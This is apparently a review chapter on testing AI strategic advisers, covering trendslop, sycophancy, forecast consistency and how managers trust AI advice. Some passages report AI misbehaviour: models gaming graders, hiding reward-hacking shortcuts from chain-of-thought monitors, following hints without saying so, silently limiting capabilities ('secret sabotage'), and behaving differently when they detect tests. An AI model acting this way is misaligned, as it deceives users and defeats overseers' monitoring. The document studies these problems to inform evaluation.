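Another danger is that a model trained on a judge's marks may learn to please the judge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would value, even when the user wants something else. This is one user's view, but it is what one would expect if the grader has consistent biases. EuroExec can't rule out the problem, because none of its six models had been trained to please its judge.

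### Newer models and longer projects

EuroExec's models are no longer the latest. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's internal test of long projects in fields such as consulting and finance. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

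Some experts have also judged whole research projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers with two unpublished AI papers gave the papers' research questions to AI agents. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. The researchers reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats to the papers instead of changing course. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. But the agents' logs record the unspent money and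 the abandoned aims, so evidence of these doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Both are failures of strategic judgment about when to give up and how to use resources.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of the bias by using blind review. AI agents received a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote research proposals, which experts compared with human papers published in the field in 2026. The proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. These experts distinguished polish from mastery, which is some reassurance about Goldman's worry that people mistake the first for the second.

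The comparison still favours people, because many bad human ideas never become papers. The experts also gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. We can't determine from their marks whether these ideas were bad or whether they were good ideas that experts don't yet appreciate, as happened with Airbnb when investors thought little of it.

### Looking right and being right

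All these marks are opinions about advice that nobody had followed. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim checked that their investors' scores matched the accelerator's decisions, but those decisions were also opinions. Tetlock's experts predicted events poorly, so an AI adviser could match expert opinion exactly and still give bad advice, or lose marks for a strategy that would have worked.

In some fields, researchers can judge proposals by their results instead of by opinion, for example by running two proposed experiments and seeing which works better. A model that fails to match experts' preferences might still predict those results well. But nobody can try all three of the grocery chain's options and compare the results.

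Expert marking is most useful for finding faults that would make advice bad however events turned out, such as a recommendation without a price. It is much less useful for showing that a recommendation is right. The grocery checklist requires a clear choice, reasons for rejecting the alternatives, risks, costs and several comparisons, but it does not specify which option the chain should choose. A memo recommending the joint venture and one recommending the German stores could both meet all eight requirements.

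## Tests for fashionable, flattering and inconsistent advice

A tester can check whether an AI adviser's choice among the grocery chain's three options depends on the right things, even though nobody can find out which option is best. One way is to change a detail that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, and see whether the recommendation changes. Another is to give the adviser the problems of many different companies and see whether it recommends the same thing to all of them.

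### The same strategy for every company

*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, Harvard Business Review, 2026) describes a test of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on seven business dilemmas with two options each. The dilemmas included whether to sell a distinctive product at a premium or a standard product cheaply, whether to use technology to replace staff or to help them, and whether to favour long-term or short-term results. Each model answered each question 50 times.

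Almost all the models preferred making a distinctive product, helping staff and focusing on the long term. The only major disagreement was over whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones. Romasanta and colleagues call this advice "trendslop" and blame training text that makes "differentiation" sound inspiring and "commoditization" dreary. Walmart and Costco got rich by keeping prices low, but far fewer blog posts praise supply chains than differentiation.

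The researchers say that neutral models would have chosen each option about half the time. That is a poor standard for questions that give little information about the company. Suppose differentiation is right for 60% of companies. A model that always recommends it will be right 60% of the time, while a model that chooses at random will count as neutral but be right only 50% of the time.

Changing the company is a better test. In more than 15,000 trials, the researchers told ChatGPT that it was advising different organizations, such as a tech startup, a bank or a nonprofit, with varying amounts of detail. The share of fashionable answers changed by only 11% on average, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. Good advice should probably vary more than that, but Romasanta and colleagues don't report that any of the descriptions made one option clearly right. A stronger test would describe one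 company with the lowest costs in a market where buyers care only about price, and another with a patented product that nobody can copy. A model that recommended differentiation to both would clearly be wrong about the first.

Better prompts did not help much either. In another 15,000 or more trials, the researchers told ChatGPT that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised it a reward. On differentiation and on helping staff, none of the changes they tried moved the answers by as much as 2%. On the other five dilemmas the answers moved by 22% on average, mostly because the researchers swapped the order of the two options, which alone made the fashionable answer 19% less likely. This is the clearest failure in the study, because no fact about any company could justify changing the advice when the options are reordered.

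When ChatGPT didn't have to choose between two options, it often recommended both. Romasanta and colleagues consider this a warning sign, because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up being neither. The warning is less convincing for some of their other dilemmas, since plenty of companies improve their existing products while working on new ones. Their advice to ask a model for the strongest case for the unfashionable option is sensible for both kinds of dilemma.

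They also compare the models to a junior consultant who repeats whatever is popular, but they didn't test any consultants. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington already accuse human consultants of selling an "impression of value". Models may well have learned to give fashionable advice from the human consultants they are replacing.

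### Vague questions and bad orders

When chief executives describe a problem, they often reveal which answer they want. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give that answer. It comes partly from training on people's ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already think.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, first tested whether models notice that a question is unclear. They wrote 30 management problems, each with three deliberate ambiguities. In one problem, a company builds an AI companion. The company's rules forbid features that make users dependent, but an investor demands the highest possible daily use. An upcoming safety summit will affect the launch in an unstated way, and the product must achieve "broad market adoption", which is left undefined.

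The researchers sorted ambiguities into four types: missing context, vague terms, conflicting instructions and unclear wording. Every problem contained three of the four, and the models had to name exactly three. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96% right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92%, GPT-5.1 got 88% and DeepSeek 3.2 got 83%.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because picking three of the four types at random would get 75% right. The task amounts to identifying the absent type. The published figures imply that Gemini did this correctly for 26 of the 30 problems and DeepSeek for 15, while guessing would get 7 or 8. The models were also given definitions and examples and told that something was unclear, whereas a real adviser has to notice this unprompted. Three management academics averaged 87% on a sample of 15 problems, close to the models' scores, although the researchers may have scored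 the academics and the models differently.

The academics then answered Gemini's clarifying questions, and Gemini gave advice on both the vague and the clarified problems. An AI judge gave the advice an average of 3.15 out of 5 for respecting the constraints when the problems were vague and 4.53 when they were clarified. But it rated the advice about equally ready to carry out in both cases, so a manager can't tell from a clear action plan whether Gemini understood the problem or guessed at the missing details.

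To test for sycophancy, Ozturk Birim and colleagues put a bad instruction into each of three problems. One defined broad adoption of a cure for global loneliness as 100 users in the first month. Another required a company to move half of its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. The third told the model to invent the cause of an incident to meet a customer's deadline.

| Bad instruction | Claude | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
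|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users is broad adoption | Challenged | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Move half the customers, lose no sales | Challenged | Challenged | Weakly challenged | Accepted |
| Invent a cause | Challenged | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted |

The models accepted the bad instruction in 5 of 12 answers. DeepSeek's plan for the incident included firing the entire night shift. With only 12 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%, even if the answers were independent.

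The second instruction is also more feasible than the researchers think, because new customers could make up for the lost bottle sales. GPT-5.1 spotted the difficulty and tried to redefine the goals so that the company could meet them. The researchers marked this as a weak challenge, but a board might prefer it to a refusal.

The test also does not separate flattery from failing to notice a mistake. A tester could distinguish them by presenting the same plan twice, once as the chief executive's favourite idea and once as a rival's. If the model approves the first and criticises the second, it is responding to the person and not the plan. No managers took the test, and people who report to a chief executive have their own reasons to agree with him, so it is unknown whether managers would have objected more often.

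### Probabilities that can't all be right

Forecasts allow a more exact test, because the probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%. Suppose a board asks an adviser how likely its largest customer is to renew a contract and gets 60%. If someone asks in another chat how likely the customer is not to renew and gets 50%, the total is 110%, so at least one answer is wrong.

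*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses the same numbers to explain the classic way of measuring this fault. In the example, someone sells the adviser two tickets at prices that match its own probabilities. The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the customer renews. The second costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the customer doesn't. The adviser pays $1.10 and gets back $1, so it loses 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists if and only if a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability.

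Nobody will sell these tickets to a board's adviser, but the inconsistency also costs accuracy. Lowering both probabilities by 5 points, to 55% and 45%, improves the average Brier score in either case:

*if the customer renews: (0.4² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.205, which falls to (0.45² + 0.45²) / 2 = 0.2025*

*if not: (0.6² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.305, which falls to (0.55² + 0.55²) / 2 = 0.3025*.

Making the numbers in a forecast add up is certain to improve it, but the improvement is tiny because most of the error comes from not knowing what will happen.

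Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten consistency rules. One of them suits strategic questions. If an adviser gives a 40% chance that the board fires its chief executive, and a 50% chance of a profit if that happens, the adviser must give a 20% chance to both happening. Models that followed the rules better also forecast more accurately, and for some rules the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers corrected a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the rules, the forecasts did not follow the other rules any better or become more accurate.

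Models are much more consistent when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues tested three models on three consistency rules, using questions from ForecastBench. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 scenario in 30 for Google's smaller Gemma 4. A board should therefore ask related questions together, but a tester should ask them separately, because a model that can see its first answer can make the second consistent just by subtracting the first from 100%.

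The size of the fault varies widely between models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, for the chances of various share price movements. They then calculated how much profit per dollar staked someone could guarantee by betting against each model. For an event and its opposite, this profit is half the difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%, so a sum of 110% gives 5 cents. The best model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.2 cents. The worst, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 20 cents, equivalent to a sum of 140%. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more consistent models again tended to be more accurate.

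Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to their questions for GPT-OSS-120B. The model became less consistent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The worst remarks, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", made the guaranteed profit several times larger, though it was still small because it had started so low. But executives usually express some feeling about a merger when they describe it, so remarks like this are likely to be common in practice.

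A model's probabilities may reasonably differ when a user tells it to play an optimist and then a pessimist. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews therefore recommends testing consistency within a single role.

These tests are attractive for strategy because they give a result immediately. Andrews and Sarkar ran their test on share prices ten years ahead, which no tournament could score until 2035. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028.

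Consistency can also improve forecasts if a system uses it to find mistakes in the reasoning. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answer clusters of related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. They trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind all the answers and revise them together. This cut inconsistency by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. An untrained model that did the same job removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate, worsening the Brier score by 4%.

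### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Clients usually judge advice by its reasons, but a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions that contained misleading hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and rewarded them for following the hints. After training, 88% of the models' responses followed a hint without acknowledging it. An adviser that did this could adopt the chairman's view and then support it with analysis that looks independent.

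Many models write out working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these notes to look for bad behaviour, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how training can make them less useful for this. A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that penalised shortcuts mentioned in the notes, meaning ways of getting the reward without doing the task properly.

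Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the notes, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Anyone who read only the notes would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure on the notes, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

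The same thing could happen to an adviser if its developer penalised memos that admitted to guessing, because the easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to keep guessing without admitting it.

Training can also make stated reasons more honest. After Turpin and colleagues trained a model to admit when a hint had influenced it, only 6% of its later responses followed a hint without saying so. Most models also struggle to disguise their notes on request. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about how to write its notes only 0.3% of the time. But Cheng notes that Gemini models are better at this, and Google's training run changed what the notes contained without anyone asking the model to hide anything.

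A client who sees only the finished memo can still test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it. If an adviser rejects the 300 Italian stores because the grocery chain has too much debt, the client can ask again with the debt removed. If the adviser still rejects the stores but now cites labour costs, debt may not have been the reason. The test isn't conclusive, since a plan can be bad for two reasons, but an adviser that finds a new objection every time has probably decided against the plan in advance.

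Human experts can't always explain their judgments either, as the neonatal nurses showed, so a poorly explained judgment may still be good. But a client can't check it by reading the explanation.

### A slant that many advisers share

An adviser may also lean towards certain answers because of a choice its developer made. A company that sells cloud computing could train its model to recommend cloud computing. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 was silently limiting its capabilities for AI researchers and developers, which led to accusations of "secret sabotage". Users can't allow for such a limit if they don't know about it, whatever the reason for it.

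Human advisers also have interests, as the cancer drug reports that Goldman cites showed. An interest that affects advice is in some ways easier to detect in a model, because a tester can swap the names of two suppliers in a thousand questions, leave everything else the same, and count how often the model still recommends the same name.

Training can also produce a slant that nobody intended. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes models that researchers trained to use 19th-century names for birds. The models began to express 19th-century opinions on other subjects, including that women belong in the home. Someone who saw only the bird names in the training data would be unlikely to test for those opinions.

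Some slants appear only under certain conditions. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded. A model that did the opposite, behaving well in tests and badly in use, would pass most of the tests described here. This is a growing concern because newer models are better at recognising tests. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Google's latest model is much better at this, though he finds it unclear how much it affects the results.

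A slant does more damage when many leaders consult the same model. Suppose 100 companies each face a decision that an adviser gets wrong 30% of the time. If they use 100 independent advisers, about 30 companies will make the mistake. If they all ask one model the same question, there may be a 30% chance that all 100 make it. The average number of mistakes is 30 in both cases, but an economy can absorb 30 failures in an industry more easily than 100.

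Advice that might be right for one company can also be wrong when a model gives it to all of that company's competitors. Suppose ten coffee chains compete in a city where premium customers are worth $100 million a year in profit and budget customers are worth $60 million. If a model tells all ten to go premium and they split the profit equally, each earns $10 million, though any one of them could have earned $60 million by being the only chain to serve budget customers.

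Consulting a second model may not help, since the seven models in the trendslop study mostly leaned the same way and their agreement would be easy to mistake for confirmation. Human consultants also read the same books and follow the same fashions, but no study has yet measured whether they agree with each other more or less than the models do.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Failing these tests can disqualify an adviser, but passing them doesn't show that its advice is good. An adviser that always recommended the cheapest option would be a terrible strategist, yet it would pass nearly every test in this section. Its recommendations would vary from company to company but not with the order of the options or the chief executive's mood, and it would always give its true reason. Andrews and Sarkar give an equivalent example for forecasts, in which someone is certain that every share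 price will rise by exactly 150%, and those probabilities are perfectly consistent.

When a buyer is comparing models, passing a consistency test is some evidence in a model's favor, because more consistent models have tended to forecast better. But that may stop being true once developers train models to pass. The forecasts that Paleka and colleagues corrected became more consistent without becoming more accurate.

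Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it, although how much a failure matters depends on the use. If an adviser's choice between two acquisitions depends on which one the user mentions first, that choice isn't evidence for either, and the board should disregard it. The same adviser might still be useful for listing risks.

Failing these tests doesn't show that an AI adviser is worse than a person. Andrews and Sarkar note that researchers have repeatedly found that people make inconsistent probability judgments. People also disagree about the quality of strategic advice. In a study by Ozturk Birim and colleagues, 16 practising managers rated the same ten AI recommendations, and the average correlation between two managers' ratings was only 0.16, partly because nearly all the ratings were high.

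The research still lacks a study that gives people and models the same test. Consultants would remember a question if they saw it again with the options reversed, so researchers would have to give each version to a different group. With 100 consultants in each group, they would probably detect an effect of 20 percentage points, about the size of the effect found in ChatGPT.

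## What happens when people and organisations use AI advice

Even a good AI adviser helps only if people act on its good advice and reject its bad advice. In several experiments people, including professional advisers, have struggled to tell the two apart.

### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes Karim Lakhani's 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a leading strategy firm. The consultants did realistic work after being randomly assigned to have no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time but is now long out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AI can do today. It is still useful for understanding how people respond when a model is wrong.

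About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included proposing ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. Graders gave the work an average of 4.4 out of 10 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the course. Consultants with AI also worked about 25% faster. The half who had done worse on an earlier task without AI gained more, but the other half improved too.

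The other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers had adjusted this case until GPT-4 would get it wrong without much human guidance.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
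| Coherence and persuasiveness (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail, these figures can't show how often AI misleads consultants, but they give some idea of how often people follow a wrong answer. If GPT-4 never helped anyone who would have been wrong alone, it misled about 16% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right in the group without the course, and 29% in the group with it. If it did help some people, both shares would be higher. The course seems to have made consultants less accurate, although the difference between the two AI groups could be chance (p = 0.08).

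The persuasiveness scores are more worrying for people who read the advice. Judging by the published figures, graders who did not know which brand was right gave wrong recommendations from AI users about 7 out of 10, and right recommendations from consultants without AI about 6. A chief executive who picked the best-argued memo would often have picked a wrong one, even if she never used AI herself.

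### Examining advice or handing over the task

In the *Beyond Black Boxes* experiment, 976 managers recruited online in December 2024 each wrote a plan for the food-waste startup and then revised it. Some worked alone, some could chat with GPT-4o, and some could chat with the reduced version of Aristotle, which also ran on GPT-4o. The two chat windows looked the same, and the managers who tested Aristotle could ask it as many questions as they liked.

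The managers were very optimistic before any AI was involved. On average, they gave their own plans a 63% chance of making the startup profitable and halving restaurant food waste within five years. Those who revised alone raised their estimates by five percentage points.

Experts scored the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved AI. Plans revised with GPT-4o improved by 0.26 points more than plans that managers revised alone, while using Aristotle, a tool built for strategy, made no clear difference on average. These scores are rough because the raters agreed only weakly. Aristotle's users nevertheless raised their own estimates of success by 3.3 points more than the managers who worked alone, compared with 1.7 points more for GPT-4o's users.

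Aristotle did seem to help the 184 managers with at least ten years' managerial experience. Those who used it improved their plans by 0.42 points more than those who worked alone. According to the paper's abstract, they achieved this "without confidence inflation", but these users' confidence rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, against 0.23 for Aristotle's users as a whole. The rise may be justified, since people with better plans have reason to be more confident. Their stated inclination to rely on AI did not clearly rise.

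Managers with PhDs did worse with Aristotle, which raised their estimates of success by 8.4 points without clearly improving their plans. Of the PhDs who used Aristotle, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o. The experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their ideas. These differences fit the view that advice helps people who examine it. But there were only 113 PhDs across the three groups, and people who ask good follow-up questions may be better at planning anyway.

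Across both AI tools, users sent an average of two messages, and 39% sent just one. Those who sent one were more likely to hand over the whole task than to ask for comments on their own work. Later messages were more often requests for comments. An experiment could test whether questioning the advice improves managers' plans by randomly requiring some of them to question it before accepting it.

### Kenyan businesses and a share price

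The experts who scored these plans could not know whether the startups would succeed, but a trial in Kenya measured the sales and profits of real businesses. According to Columbia Business School, the participants were 640 entrepreneurs who ran businesses such as farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the other half received standard business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers then surveyed them about revenue and profit for roughly two and a half months.

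*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that a generative AI assistant had no detectable average effect on entrepreneurs' business performance. The assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If half the businesses lose 10% and half gain 15%, the average gain is only 2.5%, which is hard to detect in small shops' accounts.

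The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers attribute the difference in results to which suggestions the entrepreneurs carried out. Suppose the assistant advises two restaurant owners to cut prices or open earlier for breakfast, among other ideas. An owner who knows that her customers are commuters opens earlier, while one who doesn't may cut his prices and lose money on every meal. This explanation is less certain than the difference itself, because an earlier version of the paper attributed the difference to struggling entrepreneurs asking harder questions.

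This is close to Levy's point that choosing between experts takes expertise. It also casts some doubt on the hope that AI advice will mainly help people who lack good human advisers. In the consulting experiment, the weaker half of participants gained the most, but they were working on shoe-design tasks for which GPT-4's answers were mostly usable without changes. The Kenyan entrepreneurs, by contrast, had to choose among suggestions with their own money at stake.

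In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip company Nvidia and asked them to forecast the price a month later. Half then discussed the question with each other and half consulted ChatGPT, after which they all made new forecasts. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic, more confident and less accurate, while the people who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

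The study had no group of people who reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between the groups came from bad advice and how much from useful conversation. The accuracy result also depends heavily on what happened to Nvidia's share price. If the colleagues forecast $102 and ChatGPT's users forecast $110, the colleagues are more accurate if the price ends at $98 but less accurate if it ends at $115. Everyone who forecasts the same share on the same day is judged against the same outcome, so 300 people provide far fewer than 300 independent tests. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much, and a different chart might have led to different advice.

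The rise in confidence is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on the price. Aristotle's users also became more confident. Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy therefore applies as much to people who have consulted an AI as to people relying on experience.

### When checking is worth the trouble

In a larger experiment at the Wharton business school, researchers deliberately included wrong answers in the AI advice they gave people. The experiment covered 1,372 people and about 10,000 trials, according to a summary in *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026). When the AI was wrong, people followed it 80% of the time. Access to the AI also made them more confident, although half of its answers were wrong.

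Real assistants are wrong much less often than that, at least on everyday questions, so the participants had little reason to expect so many errors. But The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that discusses the experiment, argues that an AI that is usually right is also dangerous, because people convince themselves they are still checking it. If an assistant is right 19 times out of 20, a manager who checks everything will spend most of her effort confirming correct answers.

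It can be sensible to skip the check. The loss at which checking starts to pay is

*cost of the check / (chance of an error × chance that the check finds it)*.

Suppose an AI adviser is wrong 5% of the time, and a check costs $2,000 in staff time and finds half of all errors. The check is worth its cost if an error would lose more than 2,000 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $80,000. A manager can reasonably accept the adviser's choice of office printer, but ought to check its advice on an acquisition. However, people form the habit of accepting answers on small decisions, and may carry it over to large ones. Strategic errors are also harder to find, so the same check might find only one in ten of them.

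### What executives say about their own trust

Executives make the decisions where checking matters most, and surveys suggest that they trust AI more than their staff do. In August 2026 the workplace research company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who already used AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of other workers trusted AI more than their own judgment. The 503 executives included vice presidents and owners as well as top leaders. In a group of that size, the difference between executives and managers could easily be due to chance, but the difference between either group and other workers is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

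The result is easy to exaggerate. It covers only executives who use AI. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes the question as being about "work decisions", which could mean anything from the wording of an email to a merger. Peck also points out that Charter measured executives' stated trust in AI, not whether they followed its advice when much depended on it.

Trusting AI over oneself isn't always a mistake. A manager asked to rank Kickstarter projects would have done well to defer to Gemini. Brian Elliott, who helped lead the Charter survey, thinks part of the gap between leaders and other workers comes from the work itself. Leaders mostly need summaries and high-level answers, which AI is good at, while other workers deal with specifics, where its mistakes are easier to see. If so, executives may partly be responding to better results. But they may also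 miss more of the errors, because a summary can look fine to someone who doesn't know the details it got wrong.

Elliott gives the example of a finance chief who puts the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on it. She knows the context and has spent weeks on the work, while the model was given only one document. Executives in the survey were more than twice as likely as other workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague.

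Companies that sell software or consulting have run similar surveys and reported higher figures. Associations Now's *Can AI Make Executive Decisions?* (2026) discusses a survey of British business leaders sponsored by Confluent, a technology company. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026) covers one by WalkMe, Sneider cites one by Capgemini, and Batchelder cites research by SAP.

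| Sponsor | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Executives who trust AI over their own judgment | 33% |
| Capgemini | Chief executives and finance chiefs with above-average trust in AI's output | 41% |
| WalkMe | Executives who trust AI for complex, business-critical decisions | 61% |
| Confluent | Leaders who use AI to make most of their decisions | 62% |
| SAP | Executives who trust AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice | 74% |

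The survey questions differ too much for an average of the answers to be meaningful. Confluent's figure is the most striking and among the weakest. According to Futurism, it comes from 200 owners, founders, chief executives and other leaders, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points, not counting any bias in how they were chosen. "Use AI to make" a decision could mean anything from reading an AI summary to doing what the model recommends. As a technology company, Confluent also has a commercial interest in its report's conclusion that leaders rely too much on gut feeling and need to act faster on data.

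Of the 200 leaders in the Confluent survey, 70% said they had second-guessed their own ideas when AI disagreed, 46% said they relied on AI more than on colleagues' advice, and 65% said decision-making had become less collaborative. If this is accurate, it matters for the quality of decisions as well as for office morale, because in the share-price experiment it was talking with colleagues that improved people's forecasts.

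Ordinary workers seem to trust one another more than they trust AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* describes a survey in which 72% said they would follow a coworker over an AI if the two disagreed. WalkMe found that only 9% of workers trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions.

### Boards and governments

Some boards and governments have announced that they use AI. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI services such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. The next month Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a system called Diella as the minister for public procurement.

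The three roles carry very different powers, at least on paper. Kristersson can ignore a chatbot without anyone knowing, whereas a procurement minister decides who gets public money. None of the announcements is evidence that AI improved a decision. To test that, someone would have to record what the AI recommended, what people would have done without it, and what happened afterwards. The adoption of machine advice is better documented at the venture capital firms Bonelli studied, because he could compare their investments with those of other firms.

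### Ignoring good advice

Most of these results concern people who trust AI too much. Gooen predicts that decision-makers will also often ignore AI advice, even when it is accurate. There is good evidence that people do this with older software. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make even minor errors abandoned it for less accurate human judgment. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its answers slightly.

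Executives also reject AI output for reasons other than accuracy. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey that the software company SAS commissioned of 2,700 decision-makers. Their most common reason for overriding an AI was that it hadn't sufficiently explained how it reached its answer, which they cited more than twice as often as the answer being wrong.

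Asking for an explanation may not filter out bad advice very well, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. It is still reasonable to want an explanation before staking a company on an answer. But the consultants with GPT-4 gave better-argued recommendations whether or not they had chosen the right brand. Executives who override advice because it is poorly explained could reject some accurate forecasts given only as a number and accept mistakes that are explained at length.

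The cost of overriding also grows as advisers improve. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of an adviser's wrong answers but also 10% of its right ones, and that on a yes-or-no question rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. The final accuracy is then

*with an adviser that is right 80% of the time: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%*

*with an adviser that is right 95% of the time: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 88.5%*.

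The same reviewer improves the weaker adviser by four points and makes the stronger one worse by more than six. Csaszar and colleagues met the same problem when adding an investor to their best model did not improve it. A company may still want to keep a person in charge of every recommendation for reasons of responsibility, but it shouldn't assume that doing so makes the decisions more accurate.

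### An AI strategist's credibility

Advice that only part of an organisation follows can be worth very little, even if it is right. The economist Joshua Gans explores this in a mathematical model of a company whose strategist is an AI. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, builds on a definition by the theorist Eric van den Steen, for whom a strategy is the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others. In the model, different managers make different decisions. The revenue connected with decision *k* is

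*Rₖ = αₖ (if the choice suits the market) + the sum of γₖₗ (for every other decision l that it fits with)*,

where *αₖ* is the value of getting that decision right and *γₖₗ* is the value of two decisions fitting together. Managers can disagree about what is right even when they have the same information.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this matters. A company could aim at rich customers or at ordinary ones. One manager decides what to make and another decides how to sell it. Each choice that suits the market earns $4 million, and the company earns another $10 million if the two choices match. Each manager is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. In millions of dollars, the company can expect

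*if each manager decides alone: 2 × 0.6 × 4 + (0.6² + 0.4²) × 10 = 10*

*if both follow an adviser that is right 60% of the time: 2 × 0.6 × 4 + 10 = 14.8*.

The adviser knows no more than the managers do, but it adds $4.8 million by getting them to agree. An adviser that is right 80% of the time but persuades only one of them brings the total to $11.2 million. If both managers followed the same coin toss, the company could expect $14 million. The value of agreement may be a more charitable explanation of why Arrow's commanding general wanted worthless weather forecasts "for planning purposes", since they let everyone plan for the same weather.

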